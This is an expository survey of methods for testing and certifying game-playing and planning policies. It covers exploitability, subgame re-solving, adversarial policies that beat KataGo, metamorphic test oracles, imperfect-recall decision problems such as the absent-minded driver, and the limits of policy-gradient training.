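*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses exact best responses for a similar reason. Playing against a fixed set of opponents can reward an agent for exploiting their mistakes while leaving it vulnerable to other opponents. For these small and medium-sized games, the exploitability figure certifies a policy's worst-case loss.

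### Re-solving with a neural policy

In *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games*, Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) apply DeepStack's idea to policies made entirely of neural networks. They start with a trained policy, called the blueprint, and keep training it during play on the part of the game still ahead. Their opening example shows why even a correct belief isn't enough to make this safe.

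Two players each choose heads or tails. Player 1 gets 1 if both choose heads, 2 if both choose tails, and nothing otherwise, and player 2 loses whatever player 1 wins. In equilibrium both choose heads with probability 2/3. Suppose player 1 re-solves her decision with the correct belief that player 2 has chosen heads with probability 2/3. Heads is worth 2/3 to her and tails is worth 1/3 × 2 = 2/3, so every policy is a best response, including always choosing heads. Her one-step gain is zero. But if she always chooses heads, player 2 can switch to tails, and she then gets nothing.

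A *resolving gadget* prevents this by adding an imaginary choice at the start of the re-solved part. In each hidden situation, the opponent can either play on or stop and take the payoff he could have got against the blueprint. If the blueprint chooses heads half the time, player 1's expected payoff is 1 when the opponent has chosen tails. Always choosing heads would reduce this to 0, so an opponent with tails would play on, and the solver would learn to avoid that policy. If the solver finds an exact equilibrium of this modified game and the stopping values are correct, the new policy is no more exploitable than the blueprint.

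Kubicek and colleagues meet neither condition exactly, because they train for a limited time and use a neural network's estimates as stopping values. They tested the method in three small games: a card-bidding game called Goofspiel, a tiny poker game called Leduc hold'em, and Battleship on a 2 × 2 board. Re-solving made weak blueprints much less exploitable, but in Goofspiel and Leduc it made the strongest ones slightly *more* exploitable. The researchers suspect that insufficient training time and noise in the estimates caused this. A method proven safe with exact values can therefore still make a policy more exploitable when learned estimates replace those values.

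They also prove a bound for a simpler method, which penalises the new policy for moving away from the blueprint. If the blueprint's exploitability is ε, the strength of the penalty is η and no payoff exceeds 1 in size, the new exploitability is at most

$$\varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{4\varepsilon}{\eta}}.$$

With ε = 0.01 and η = 1, the bound is 0.21, so the guarantee allows exploitability to rise to 21 times its original level. The guarantee also applies only to solving the whole game this way. Re-solving parts separately can push the total above the bound.

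*Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, uses sequential rationality to improve the policies found with the gadget. An ordinary equilibrium of the modified game puts few constraints on how the program plays in situations where the opponent would rather stop, because those situations are off the equilibrium path. The paper looks for a form of sequential equilibrium, which requires sensible play there too. In its experiments, this improved the policies about as much as re-solving without any protection, but with a proof that the result is no worse than the blueprint.

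For large games, Kubicek and colleagues could only test the policies by playing them against each other. In a larger version of Battleship, a policy with re-solving won over 80% of its games against one without it. The unprotected method often did better than the gadget in these matches, although it has no guarantee against an opponent who adapts to it. These results help in choosing a program to play with, but as the poker competitions showed, they are weak evidence of how much a determined opponent could win.

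## Searching for failures of strong Go and planning agents

A tester can find out how much a determined opponent could win by training one. The tester then needs only one policy that beats the policy under test, rather than a check of every decision. Local best response builds such an opponent for poker using rules of thumb about poker hands. Researchers have since replaced those rules with learning, and the opponents they trained have beaten some of the strongest Go programs. Others have tested planning programs, which have no opponent, in a similar way by searching for states from which the program does worse than it could.

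### Learning a best response

The best response to a fixed policy is the optimal policy in a single-agent decision problem, so Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues look for it with ordinary reinforcement learning in *Approximate Exploitability* (2020). Their method, approximate best response (ABR), works much like AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go and chess by playing against itself. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a tree search uses these estimates to look ahead. The network learns to imitate the search's choice of moves and to predict the results of the games.

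ABR differs from AlphaZero mainly in how its search predicts the opponent's moves. AlphaZero assumes the opponent plays as AlphaZero would, while ABR uses the fixed policy it is meant to beat. If the opponent has hidden cards, ABR samples them from the opponent's range. As with local best response, ABR's average winnings are a lower bound on exploitability.

In small games, Timbers and colleagues could compare ABR with an exact best response. Against neural policies, ABR won 93% as much as the exact best response in Leduc hold'em and 97% as much in Liar's Dice. But the exact calculation for Leduc takes 30 microseconds and ABR took 150 seconds, so ABR is worth using only where the exact calculation is impossible.

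They also compared ABR with local best response in Texas hold'em, against simple policies whose exploitability they could calculate. Against a player who always calls, ABR won 69% of the possible amount and local best response won 99%. Against a player who acts at random, ABR won 99% and local best response won 65%. Local best response makes an assumption about future play that is exactly right for the player who always calls, but beating the random player takes several steps of planning. How close a search gets to the true exploitability therefore depends on which flaw it has to find.

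For chess and Go, Timbers and colleagues trained their own version of AlphaZero. In chess, ABR learned to beat a copy saved after 50,000 training steps, but not the copies saved after 100,000 steps or more. The researchers suspect that ABR never won a game against the later copies, so had nothing to learn from. Even with search, their AlphaZero could not beat the chess program Stockfish above level 5, so it almost certainly had weaknesses that ABR missed.

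In Go, ABR learned to beat the agent no matter how much the agent searched, although the exploit took longer to find when the agent searched more. ABR played until the board was nearly full and both sides passed, which ends the game. The agent's network rated the position as a certain win for the agent, but ABR won under the computer's scoring rules. Human players would have removed ABR's dead stones and counted a win for the agent. The flaw is real under the computer's rules, but it is weak evidence about how well the agent plays Go in general.

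Exploitability is also a crude measure in such games. A strong chess program that loses to one clever line of play is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest looking at how much training it takes to find an exploit.

### Beating KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Training its latest network had taken the equivalent of one graphics processor running for over 15,000 days. They estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it examines 4,096 positions per move.

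Wang and colleagues' adversary plays against a frozen copy of KataGo and learns only from its own moves. Like ABR, it uses the victim's network to predict the victim's replies, so the attacker must be able to run the network but does not need to see its weights. An untrained adversary would lose almost every game and learn little, so they started with early versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger version, or allowed KataGo more search, whenever the adversary won often enough.

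The first adversary was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It used a trick similar to ABR's, getting KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the computer's scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

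They trained a second adversary against the repaired program, and it found a flaw in the play itself. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. It won all 1,048 games against the repaired program playing without search, and 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original program searching 4,096 positions per move. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer. Training this adversary took 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

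If each side played black equally often, these results show that KataGo's exploitability is close to the worst possible. The match is then symmetric, so a perfect player would win at least half of its games, counting draws as half a win. KataGo won 2.7% of its games when it searched 4,096 positions per move, so its exploitability is at least about 0.47, out of a possible 0.5.

The adversary plays Go so poorly that human amateurs beat it, but people can learn its method. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without a computer's help. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the flaw before.

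### What the defeats imply about KataGo's single moves

If we hold the adversary's policy fixed, KataGo faces a single-agent problem that always ends, and the amateurs who beat the adversary have a better policy for it. By the one-shot deviation principle, there must be at least one position where KataGo could improve its chances against this adversary by changing a single move and then playing as usual.

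The gain from that move may be small. Suppose an amateur makes 150 moves per game and wins 90% of games, while KataGo wins 3%. The performance difference lemma then guarantees only a gain of about 0.6 percentage points at some position, which a tester could easily mistake for noise.

KataGo's training resembles a single-step check. The tree search looks for better moves than the network's, and the network learns to copy them. But this happens only at positions that arise in training, and Wang and colleagues' results suggest that ordinary self-play gave KataGo too little experience of these rings. The search also relies on the network's estimates. In the games it lost, KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A tester who computed one-step gains from these estimates would have found almost none, since no move can add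 more than one percentage point to a 99% chance.

KataGo's defeats are therefore strong evidence that an agent can play extremely well in ordinary games and still make serious mistakes in positions it rarely reaches. They are not evidence against single-step certificates, because nobody had certified KataGo's one-step gains. They also don't cast doubt on its strength against opponents who play normally.

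### Attempts to repair the flaw

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a network that examined only 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games even when those networks examined 4,096 positions per move.

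In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) attacked later KataGo networks and tried two more defences. In one, they alternately trained a victim and an adversary against each other for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local rule for judging whether stones are safe, and that this rule might fail for large groups.

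The table shows how often ring attacks beat each program, using the adversary that did best at the stated amount of search.

| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more such training | 65,536 | 56% |
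| After nine rounds against adversaries | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defended programs usually beat the adversaries they had trained against but lost to new ones that made slightly different rings, although humans find all the variants about equally easy to handle. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated flaw in the December 2023 network. An adversary could get the network to give away two stones for no reason. KataGo then needed to capture a stone in return, but the rule against repeating a position forbade it. This adversary won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but did worse against deeper search.

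The transformer also lost, so the convolutional network cannot be the sole cause. The original adversary, which had never played the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause, because an agent that plays only copies of itself has little incentive to explore strategies that neither copy uses. They did not test this directly, and they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would avoid the flaw.

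Tseng and colleagues' results cover KataGo networks up to May 2024. They found that defending against any one fixed attack takes little computation, so training against a much larger variety of attacks may eventually work. Finding the attacks was the bottleneck in their nine rounds, taking 18 times as much computation as training the defence.

### Bugs in planning policies

In Go, a perfect player would never lose more than half of its games in an even match. A planning agent may face situations where every policy fails. A car may crash because another driver left it no way out, and the crash is then no evidence of a bad policy. Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, therefore define a bug as a state *s* from which the policy does worse than it could, so that

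$$V^\pi(s) \ne V^*(s).$$

The value can be the cost of reaching the goal, or 1 if the policy reaches the goal and 0 if it does not. The policy may act correctly at a buggy state and make its mistake later.

Steinmetz and colleagues considered defining a bug as a wrong action instead, but decided against it because of an example. Two neighbouring states each have an exit to the goal and a road to the other state. The policy takes the road from both, so it goes back and forth forever. Neither action is wrong if the agent acts optimally afterwards, because it could still exit from the next state. The one-step gain reveals the flaw, since taking the exit raises the value from 0 to 1.

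If a plan reaches the goal from a state where the policy fails, some one-shot deviation from the policy is profitable. The tester can find it by undoing the plan's changes to the policy one at a time, as in the proof of the one-shot deviation principle, but it may be many steps away from the state where the tester first saw the failure.

One test from Steinmetz and colleagues tries every sequence of up to two actions from a state and then follows the policy. If any sequence gives a better result than following the policy from the start, the state is a bug. The test confirmed 98% of the avoidable failures in a transport task, but only 20% in VisitAll, where the agent has to visit a set of locations. In the other 80%, changing the first two actions did not improve the result.

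Planning programs can often quickly calculate an optimistic bound, a cost that no plan can beat, but this bound does not show that any plan has a lower cost than the policy's. Steinmetz and colleagues prove that a tester who already has pessimistic bounds cannot confirm any more bugs by adding optimistic ones, even by comparing the bounds for two different states. With bounds alone, the tester can confirm a bug only by finding a better solution than the policy's.

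Steinmetz and colleagues tested neural policies in ten standard planning domains. To get varied test states, they took random walks from states they already had, favouring actions that led to states from which the policy needed many steps. In Scanalyzer, the policy had solved all 50 benchmark tasks, but on average it failed from 28.5% of the test states although the goal was reachable. With unbiased random walks, the failure rate was 4%, so the result depended heavily on how the states were generated. In Gripper, the policy always reached the goal, but a plan-improvement program found a shorter plan from 90% of the test states. For each task, the researchers allowed up to five hours to generate at most 200 states and ten hours to check them.

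### Using a harder state to expose a bug

*Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to confirm bugs without searching for a better plan. Suppose we test a driving policy in two traffic situations that are identical except that one has an extra car. Any policy that avoids crashing when the extra car is present can be adapted to avoid crashing when it is absent, by driving as if the car were there. If the policy under test crashes more often without the extra car, it must be making avoidable mistakes.

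Write $P^\pi(s)$ for the probability that the policy fails from state *s*, and $P^*(s)$ for the lowest probability that any policy can achieve. If state *t* is no harder than state *s*, then $P^*(t) \le P^*(s)$. If the policy nevertheless fails more often from *t*, then

$$P^\pi(t) > P^\pi(s) \ge P^*(s) \ge P^*(t),$$

so *t* is a bug. The difference between the policy's two failure rates is a lower bound on its avoidable failures. If it crashes 10% of the time with the extra car and 30% without it, at least 20 percentage points of the 30% are avoidable, although we still do not know the optimal policy.

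In software testing, a metamorphic relation is a rule about how a program's output should change when its input changes. A test oracle is a method of deciding whether a test has revealed a fault, so Eniser and colleagues call theirs a metamorphic oracle. Its proof requires that *t* be no harder than *s*. This is easy to accept for the missing car, but they rely more on intuition in their other two games, where a spacecraft lands on lower ground and a two-legged robot walks on smoother ground.

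The driving game was small enough to build a perfect oracle, which reported 589 bugs on average, while the metamorphic oracle reported 553. Each run lasted up to 24 hours on a machine with 48 processors. In the spacecraft game, at least half of the failures were unavoidable, so counting every crash as a bug would have greatly overstated the number of bugs.

The 553 reported bugs may include some false alarms. Eniser and colleagues estimated each failure rate from 50 runs and compared each state with up to 500 harder ones. Suppose failures are unavoidable and the true failure rate is 10% from every one of these states. At least one of the harder states will almost certainly look safer by chance, and the oracle will report a false bug. Eniser and colleagues left confidence bounds to future work.

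A faster version of the oracle fixes the random events and runs the policy once from each state. It found 71 bugs in the driving game, 59 in the spacecraft game and 13 in the walking game. A perfect oracle found 80 in the driving game. A failure in a single run can be bad luck, because a good policy may take a reasonable risk and still fail. But in the spacecraft game, 98% of these bugs also qualified as bugs under the test based on failure rates.

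Later work has made such oracles easier to obtain. In *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023) derive them automatically for planning tasks and report that these oracles find bugs much faster than search-based ones. *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (2026) compares a policy with others produced during its own training. If one of the others does better from some state, that state is a bug, and the oracle doesn't need a planner to find the better solution.

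Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) argue in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* that a hundred similar crashes reveal little more than one. They use an evolutionary search that rewards differences in the policy's behavior, and report that it finds more diverse faults without a larger testing budget.

*Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool that brings together several of these methods. It wraps the functions that reset a simulator and advance it by one step, so the tester can change the starting conditions, the physics or the agent's observations and record what happens. It works with one agent or several at once, and a language model can write the test cases.

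What a test in Gimitest proves depends on the rule the tester supplies. For example, Gross and colleagues suggest that a spacecraft should use more thrust if gravity doubles. This rule is reasonable, but a policy that breaks it is not necessarily suboptimal, whereas breaking Eniser and colleagues' relation would prove that a policy is suboptimal. Gross and colleagues also point out that satisfying a metamorphic relation is necessary but not sufficient for correctness. A spacecraft that crashes from every state never does worse from an easier state, so it would pass Eniser and colleagues' test.

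### When a search finds nothing

A confirmed bug proves that a policy is not optimal, and a winning adversary puts a lower bound on how much the policy can lose. As with local best response, a search that finds nothing puts no upper bound on the loss.

One might reply that if strong searchers fail again and again, this must count for something. It does, but how much depends on how likely the search was to succeed if there was a flaw to find. Suppose a tester is 90% sure that a program has a serious flaw, and a search would find such a flaw 80% of the time. If the search fails, the probability of a flaw falls to

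$$\frac{0.9\times 0.2}{0.9\times 0.2 + 0.1} \approx 64\%.$$

A second, independent search that also found no flaw would reduce it to about 26%. But a second run of the same algorithm is far from independent, because both runs may miss the same flaw for the same reason.

The Go experiments show that a failed search for a winning adversary can be misleading. The last adversary from nine rounds of defence won 42% of games against the resulting program, even when the program searched 65,536 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues also trained a separate adversary against the same program, and its win rate levelled off at 4% after about 1,400 GPU days, with the program searching 4,096 positions per move. That result alone might have suggested that the program was nearly safe at that amount of search. The last adversary from the nine rounds also beat earlier versions of the program, which had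 looked robust because the adversaries trained against them had got stuck.

A failed search is more informative if the tester has first tried the same method on a program with a known flaw. For Go, the undefended 2022 network is an obvious choice. If the search cannot find the ring attack there, its failure against a newer network means very little. Finding the attack would make that failure better evidence, though mainly about similar flaws.

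A failed search can also support the narrower claim that an attacker with the same method and computing power would probably fail. This may be all that the owner of a Go server needs to know. But the claim does not cover other methods, which may need much less computation. The last adversary from the nine rounds used 26% as much computation as its victim's training. The separate adversary used less than 5%. It did badly against deep search but won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move.

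## Agents that forget their earlier actions

The one-shot deviation principle holds only if the agent remembers what it has already done. Suppose an agent chooses L or R, forgets its choice, and then chooses L or R again. It gets 1 for two Ls, 2 for two Rs, and nothing for one of each. If the agent always chooses L, changing either choice alone lowers its reward from 1 to 0, even though always choosing R would give it 2. The example comes from *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024).

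The policy "L, then L" earns a reward of 1. If the agent changes only its first choice or only its second, the reward drops to 0, so the policy passes every single-step check even though "R, then R" earns 2.

The proof fails when it undoes the last change in the better plan, "R, then R". At the second choice, an agent whose policy is "L, then L" believes that it chose L the first time. Under that belief, switching from R back to L raises the payoff from 0 to 1, but in the plan "R, then R" the same switch lowers it from 2 to 0. A better rule for beliefs repaired the check in the earlier card-game examples, but here the belief is already correct for an agent that follows "L, then L". It becomes wrong only when the first choice changes.

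If the agent remembers its first choice, "after L" and "after R" become separate decisions, and a policy must specify an action for both. The check then finds the error whichever action the policy specifies at "after R". If it chooses L everywhere, it has a one-step gain of 2 at "after R". If it chooses R at "after R", it has a gain of 1 at the start, because switching the first choice to R now leads to a second R.

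The forgetful agent lacks perfect recall because its second information set contains two histories, L and R, in which it acted differently.

### One agent as a team

In the 1950s the economist Robert Strotz treated a person whose preferences change over time as a series of selves, each controlling one decision. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) extend this idea to forgetful agents in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. A policy is a multiselves equilibrium if its choice at each information set is the best one, given that the agent follows the policy at all its other information sets. Unlike Strotz's selves, the selves of a forgetful agent all want the same thing, but they may still fail to coordinate.

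The forgetful agent has three such equilibria. Two are "L, then L" and "R, then R". In the third, it chooses R with probability 1/3 at each step. If it does this at one step, then at the other step R earns 2 × 1/3 and L earns 1 × 2/3, so neither is better. This policy is worth 2/3, less than either of the others.

Tewolde and colleagues point out that a multiselves equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy. If two Rs yield 1,000 instead of 2, "L, then L" is still an equilibrium and yields 1. The earlier bounds on total loss, which multiply the largest one-step gain by the number of steps, would bound the loss at zero here.

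They also measure every gain from the start of the game, so correcting a mistake in a rarely visited situation yields only a small gain. Suppose an agent with memory chooses R first with probability 0.99, and wrongly chooses R again after an L. Correcting this mistake gains 1 when measured just after the L, but only 0.01 when measured from the start. The gain is always zero at an information set that the policy never reaches. By this definition, choosing L everywhere is an equilibrium even for an agent with memory. Giving the agent memory fixes the check only if the tester also measures gains at unreached states from those states themselves.

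Tewolde and colleagues argue that designers often have reasons to build AI agents that forget. Poker programs have been deliberately designed to drop unimportant details of earlier play so they can represent the present in more detail. A driving assistant that takes over after serious errors may have to judge the driver's skill without being allowed to store data about them. A system spread over many machines may act on one machine before it receives information about what happened on another, and copies of one program may have no record of what the other copies did. In all these cases the designers know exactly what the agent forgets, so its forgetting is much easier to model than a person's.

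### The absent-minded driver

The forgetful agent knows whether it is making its first or its second choice, but the driver in Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example does not. He has to leave a motorway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a dangerous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same to him, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another. Game theorists call it absentmindedness when the same information set can occur twice in one run.

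Without randomising, he can only exit at once, for 0, or end up at the motel, for 1. If he continues with probability *p* at each exit, his expected payoff is

$$4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2,$$

which is largest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. An agent that is never absentminded has no such need to randomise, because some policy without randomisation always does at least as well.

The problem arises when the driver reaches an exit and reconsiders. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so over many trips he makes 1/(1 + 2/3) = 60% of his decisions at the first exit. He therefore believes he is at the first exit with probability 0.6 and at the second with 0.4.

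Suppose he now considers continuing with some other probability *q*, at this exit and at any later one. His expected payoff is

$$0.6\,(4q - 3q^2) + 0.4\,\big(q + 4(1-q)\big).$$

At *q* = 2/3 this is 1.6, but at *q* = 1/3 it is 1.8. So he wants to abandon the plan he made before setting out, although he has learned nothing new and his preferences haven't changed. The only policy he would not want to change in this way is to continue with probability 4/9. That policy is worth about 1.19 at the start, which is less than 4/3.

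### One visit or every visit

That calculation assumes that if the driver changes his mind now, he makes the same change at every exit he reaches. Suppose instead that he can change only the present decision and will continue with probability 2/3 if he has to decide again. Exiting now earns

$$0.6\times 0 + 0.4\times 4 = 1.6.$$

If he continues at the first exit, he then faces the second, where his usual policy earns 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2. Continuing at the second exit earns 1. Continuing now is therefore worth

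$$0.6\times 2 + 0.4\times 1 = 1.6.$$

He gains nothing by favouring either action, so the optimal plan passes the check. It is the only plan that passes in this example, since at any other value of *p* one action is strictly better.

The two readings correspond to two theories of rational choice. Under causal decision theory, the driver considers only what his action causes, and exiting now does not cause him to exit elsewhere. Under evidential decision theory, he also considers what his action is evidence of, and deciding to exit here is good evidence that he decides the same way in every identical situation.

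Each theory needs suitable beliefs. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, a fair coin determines whether a woman is woken once (heads) or twice (tails), and she forgets any earlier waking. Some philosophers say that on waking she should believe in heads with probability 1/3, because a third of all wakings follow heads. Others say 1/2, because she knew she would be woken either way. The driver's 0.6 and 0.4 are frequencies of the same kind as the 1/3.

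Piccione and Rubinstein use a problem of the same structure to show that the second answer can cost money. Suppose the woman can take a bet at each waking that pays 1.10 after heads and loses 1 after tails. If she assigns heads a probability of 1/2 and considers only the present bet, she expects to gain 0.05 and accepts. But after tails she accepts twice, so on average she loses 0.45. She would refuse if she used the probability 1/3 or counted both losses.

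*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) therefore combines causal deviations with frequencies of visits, and evidential deviations with the probabilities of whole runs. For the driver, every run includes an exit, so reaching one doesn't rule out any run. An evidential driver with these beliefs values each *q* at 4*q* − 3*q*<sup>2</sup>, as he did before setting out, so he keeps to 2/3. He had reason to abandon his plan only in the calculation that combined evidential deviations with visit frequencies.

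Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, see no paradox to resolve. They hold that the driver considers different things when planning and when acting, but that the two don't conflict. *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox* argues that one can and should formulate decision problems so that no information set occurs twice in a run. That would remove the driver's problem but not the one in the first example, where neither information set recurs and "L, then L" still passes. Piccione and Rubinstein find both readings of a deviation appealing but neither valid in every case.

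The choice between the two checks matters less to someone testing a policy than to philosophers. With the right beliefs, an optimal policy passes both checks, so a policy that fails either one cannot be optimal. The remaining question is how much a tester can conclude from a pass.

### Which policies pass, and how hard they are to find

Every optimal policy passes the evidential check, and every policy that passes the evidential check also passes the causal one. A game from the 2023 paper shows that neither statement holds in reverse. At one information set, which can occur twice in a run, the agent chooses L, C or R with probabilities *l*, *c* and *r*. At another, it chooses X with probability *x* and Y otherwise. Its expected payoff is 5*lrx* + *r*(1 − *x*).

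| Policy | Expected payoff | Causal check | Evidential check |
|---|---|---|---|
| C; X | 0 | passes | fails |
| R; Y | 1 | passes | passes |
| L or R with equal probability; X | 1.25 | passes | passes |

Under "C; X", a payoff of 5 requires both an L and an R, so changing the action at a single visit never helps. Switching to an equal mix of L and R at every visit does help, and the evidential check detects this. Under "R; Y", the agent would have to change its actions at both information sets together to do better, and neither check includes such joint changes. Without absentmindedness, the two checks are identical.

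These weaker conditions matter mainly because finding an optimal policy is NP-hard for a forgetful agent. Tewolde and colleagues show this by turning a standard logic puzzle into a game. A single agent with perfect recall can find an optimal policy in time polynomial in the size of the game tree.

The puzzle is a list of *n* clauses. Each clause states a truth value for each of three variables and is satisfied if at least one variable has its stated value. Chance draws a clause, and the agent assigns a truth value to each of the clause's variables in turn. At each step it knows only the current variable, not the clause or its earlier answers. It gets 1 if its answers satisfy the clause. Because the agent must treat a variable the same way in every clause, a policy without randomisation is an assignment of truth values to the variables. A policy that always earns 1 exists exactly when some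 assignment satisfies every clause, and deciding whether such an assignment exists is NP-hard.

A small addition to this game shows that even checking whether a given policy is optimal is hard. Suppose the agent can decline to play at the start and receive 1 − 1/(2*n*). Declining is optimal if no assignment satisfies every clause, because playing on then earns at most 1 − 1/*n*, but it is not optimal if some assignment does. A fast general test of optimality would therefore quickly determine whether a satisfying assignment exists. The one-shot deviation principle provides such a test for agents with perfect recall.

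The next table summarises the results for a single agent. "Fine" precision means the permitted error can be exponentially small in the size of the game. "Coarse" precision means the computing time may grow polynomially as the error shrinks.

| Policy to find | Fine precision | Coarse precision |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Passes the evidential check | PLS-complete | polynomial time |
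| Passes the causal check | CLS-complete | polynomial time |

PLS and CLS are classes of problems solvable by repeated local improvement, though possibly only after very many steps. Computer scientists believe that CLS is the easier of the two and that neither is as hard as the hardest problems in NP. The evidential row applies only when the number of actions at each information set has a fixed limit. Without that limit, reaching even coarse precision is probably intractable.

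The causal check accepts the most bad policies, but it is also the easiest to carry out on a given policy, because it only requires comparing the individual actions at each information set. The evidential check requires considering every possible randomisation, and no efficient general method is known.

With several players, forgetting can leave a game with no Nash equilibrium. In a penalty shoot-out described in the 2024 paper, the shooter picks a side before the whistle, forgets it, and picks again just before kicking. She scores only if both choices agree and the goalkeeper dives the other way. If she favours one side, the goalkeeper dives there. If she randomises evenly both times, her choices disagree half the time, and she would do better to settle on one side. An equilibrium exists only if she can toss a coin beforehand and remember the result, which would be a form of memory. Policies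 that pass the causal check always exist, for any number of players.

### Where gradient training stops

The causal check is closely connected to learning. Suppose the driver raises his probability of continuing by a small amount δ at every exit. The chance that this changes his action at two exits in one trip is of order δ<sup>2</sup>, which is negligible, so the total effect is the sum of the effects of changing his action at one exit at a time. The slope of the expected payoff is therefore the causal gain multiplied by the expected number of visits.

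At *p* = 1/2, for example, the driver makes 1.5 decisions per trip on average and believes that he is at the first exit with probability 2/3. His expected payoff is 2 if he continues and 4/3 if he exits. The difference, 2/3, times the 1.5 decisions per trip is 1, which is the slope of 4*p* − 3*p*<sup>2</sup> at *p* = 1/2.

Tewolde and colleagues prove that a policy passes the causal check exactly when no small change in its probabilities brings a first-order improvement. Policy-gradient methods can therefore find policies that pass, but they may stop at a bad one. If the forgetful agent starts by choosing R with probability 1/4 at both decisions, following the gradient lowers both probabilities until the agent plays "L, then L". If it starts with probability 1/2, it ends up playing "R, then R".

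A network without memory, or one whose input leaves out earlier events, responds identically to all histories that give it the same input, so those histories form one information set. Piccione and Rubinstein add that an agent can be unable to tell histories apart even when it has lost no information. For example, a driver may have a perfect mental picture of every junction and still be unable to work out that he is at the seventeenth.

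### One set of weights for many states

A network that receives the full state may still be unable to change its action in one state alone, because the same weights determine its actions in every state. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) uses a small example to show how this can trap a learner.

At each step, an agent in a left or right state chooses its next state. Staying on the left costs 1 per step, staying on the right costs nothing, and switching states costs 2. If the discount factor is above 1/2, choosing right is optimal in both states. The policy has one adjustable number, θ, the probability of choosing right in either state. The learner can represent the optimal policy by setting θ = 1.

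Take a discount factor of 0.9 and a start in either state with equal probability. The expected total cost is then

$$10.5 + 17.5\,\theta - 27\,\theta^2.$$

This is 10.5 at θ = 0 and 1 at θ = 1, but it rises to about 13.3 in between. A learner that starts with θ below about 0.32 moves to θ = 0 and stays there.

A single-step check at each state would still show that the policy "always left" can be improved. In the right state, staying there once before returning to the old policy reduces the cost from 11 to 9.9. In the left state, going right once raises the cost from 10 to 11.9. The obvious fix is to change only the action in the right state, after which going right from the left state also reduces the cost. But no value of θ produces the intermediate policy, which goes left from the left state and right from the right state.

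Bhandari and Russo's main theorem gives conditions that rule out such traps. The most important is that the policy class (the set of policies that the learner can represent) is *closed under policy improvement*, meaning that if we switch every state of a policy in the class to its best one-step deviation, the resulting policy is also in the class. The second condition is that the simpler problem of choosing weights for one step, with the old policy taking over afterwards, has no suboptimal stationary points. Stationary points are points where the slope gives no direction for improvement. The starting states must also cover every state that an optimal policy visits, and the costs must vary smoothly with the weights. Together these conditions guarantee that every stationary point of the full problem is optimal.

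The proof relies on a single-step check. For any policy, the gradient of the total cost equals the gradient of the one-step problem, averaged over the states that the policy visits. A stationary point of the full problem is therefore also stationary for the one-step problem, and the second condition then implies that no policy in the class does better in the one-step problem. Since the class contains the policy that makes the best deviation in every state, the average one-step gain from these deviations must be zero. No gain is negative, so the gain is zero at essentially every starting state, and the policy is optimal from those states.

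In the two-state example, the one-step problem is linear in θ and causes no difficulty, but closure fails. Closure holds for a table with separate probabilities for each state, and for some much smaller classes that suit their task. For example, in a linear system with quadratic costs, the best one-step improvement on a linear policy is also linear. If a class is only approximately closed, Bhandari and Russo still bound how far a stationary point is from optimal.

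For tasks with a fixed number of stages and separate weights for each stage, Bhandari and Russo replace closure with a weaker condition, that the class contains a policy that is optimal from every state. The forgetful agent doesn't meet this condition, so it isn't a counterexample. It has separate probabilities for its two choices and can play "R, then R", but the best second choice is L after an L and R after an R. Because the agent can't distinguish these two states, none of its policies is optimal in both.

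These results guarantee little for a typical neural network, because its designers rarely know whether its policy class is even approximately closed. Bhandari and Russo also assume exact gradients and a simulator that can start the agent in all the important states. In general, then, we cannot certify a policy just because training has stopped improving it.

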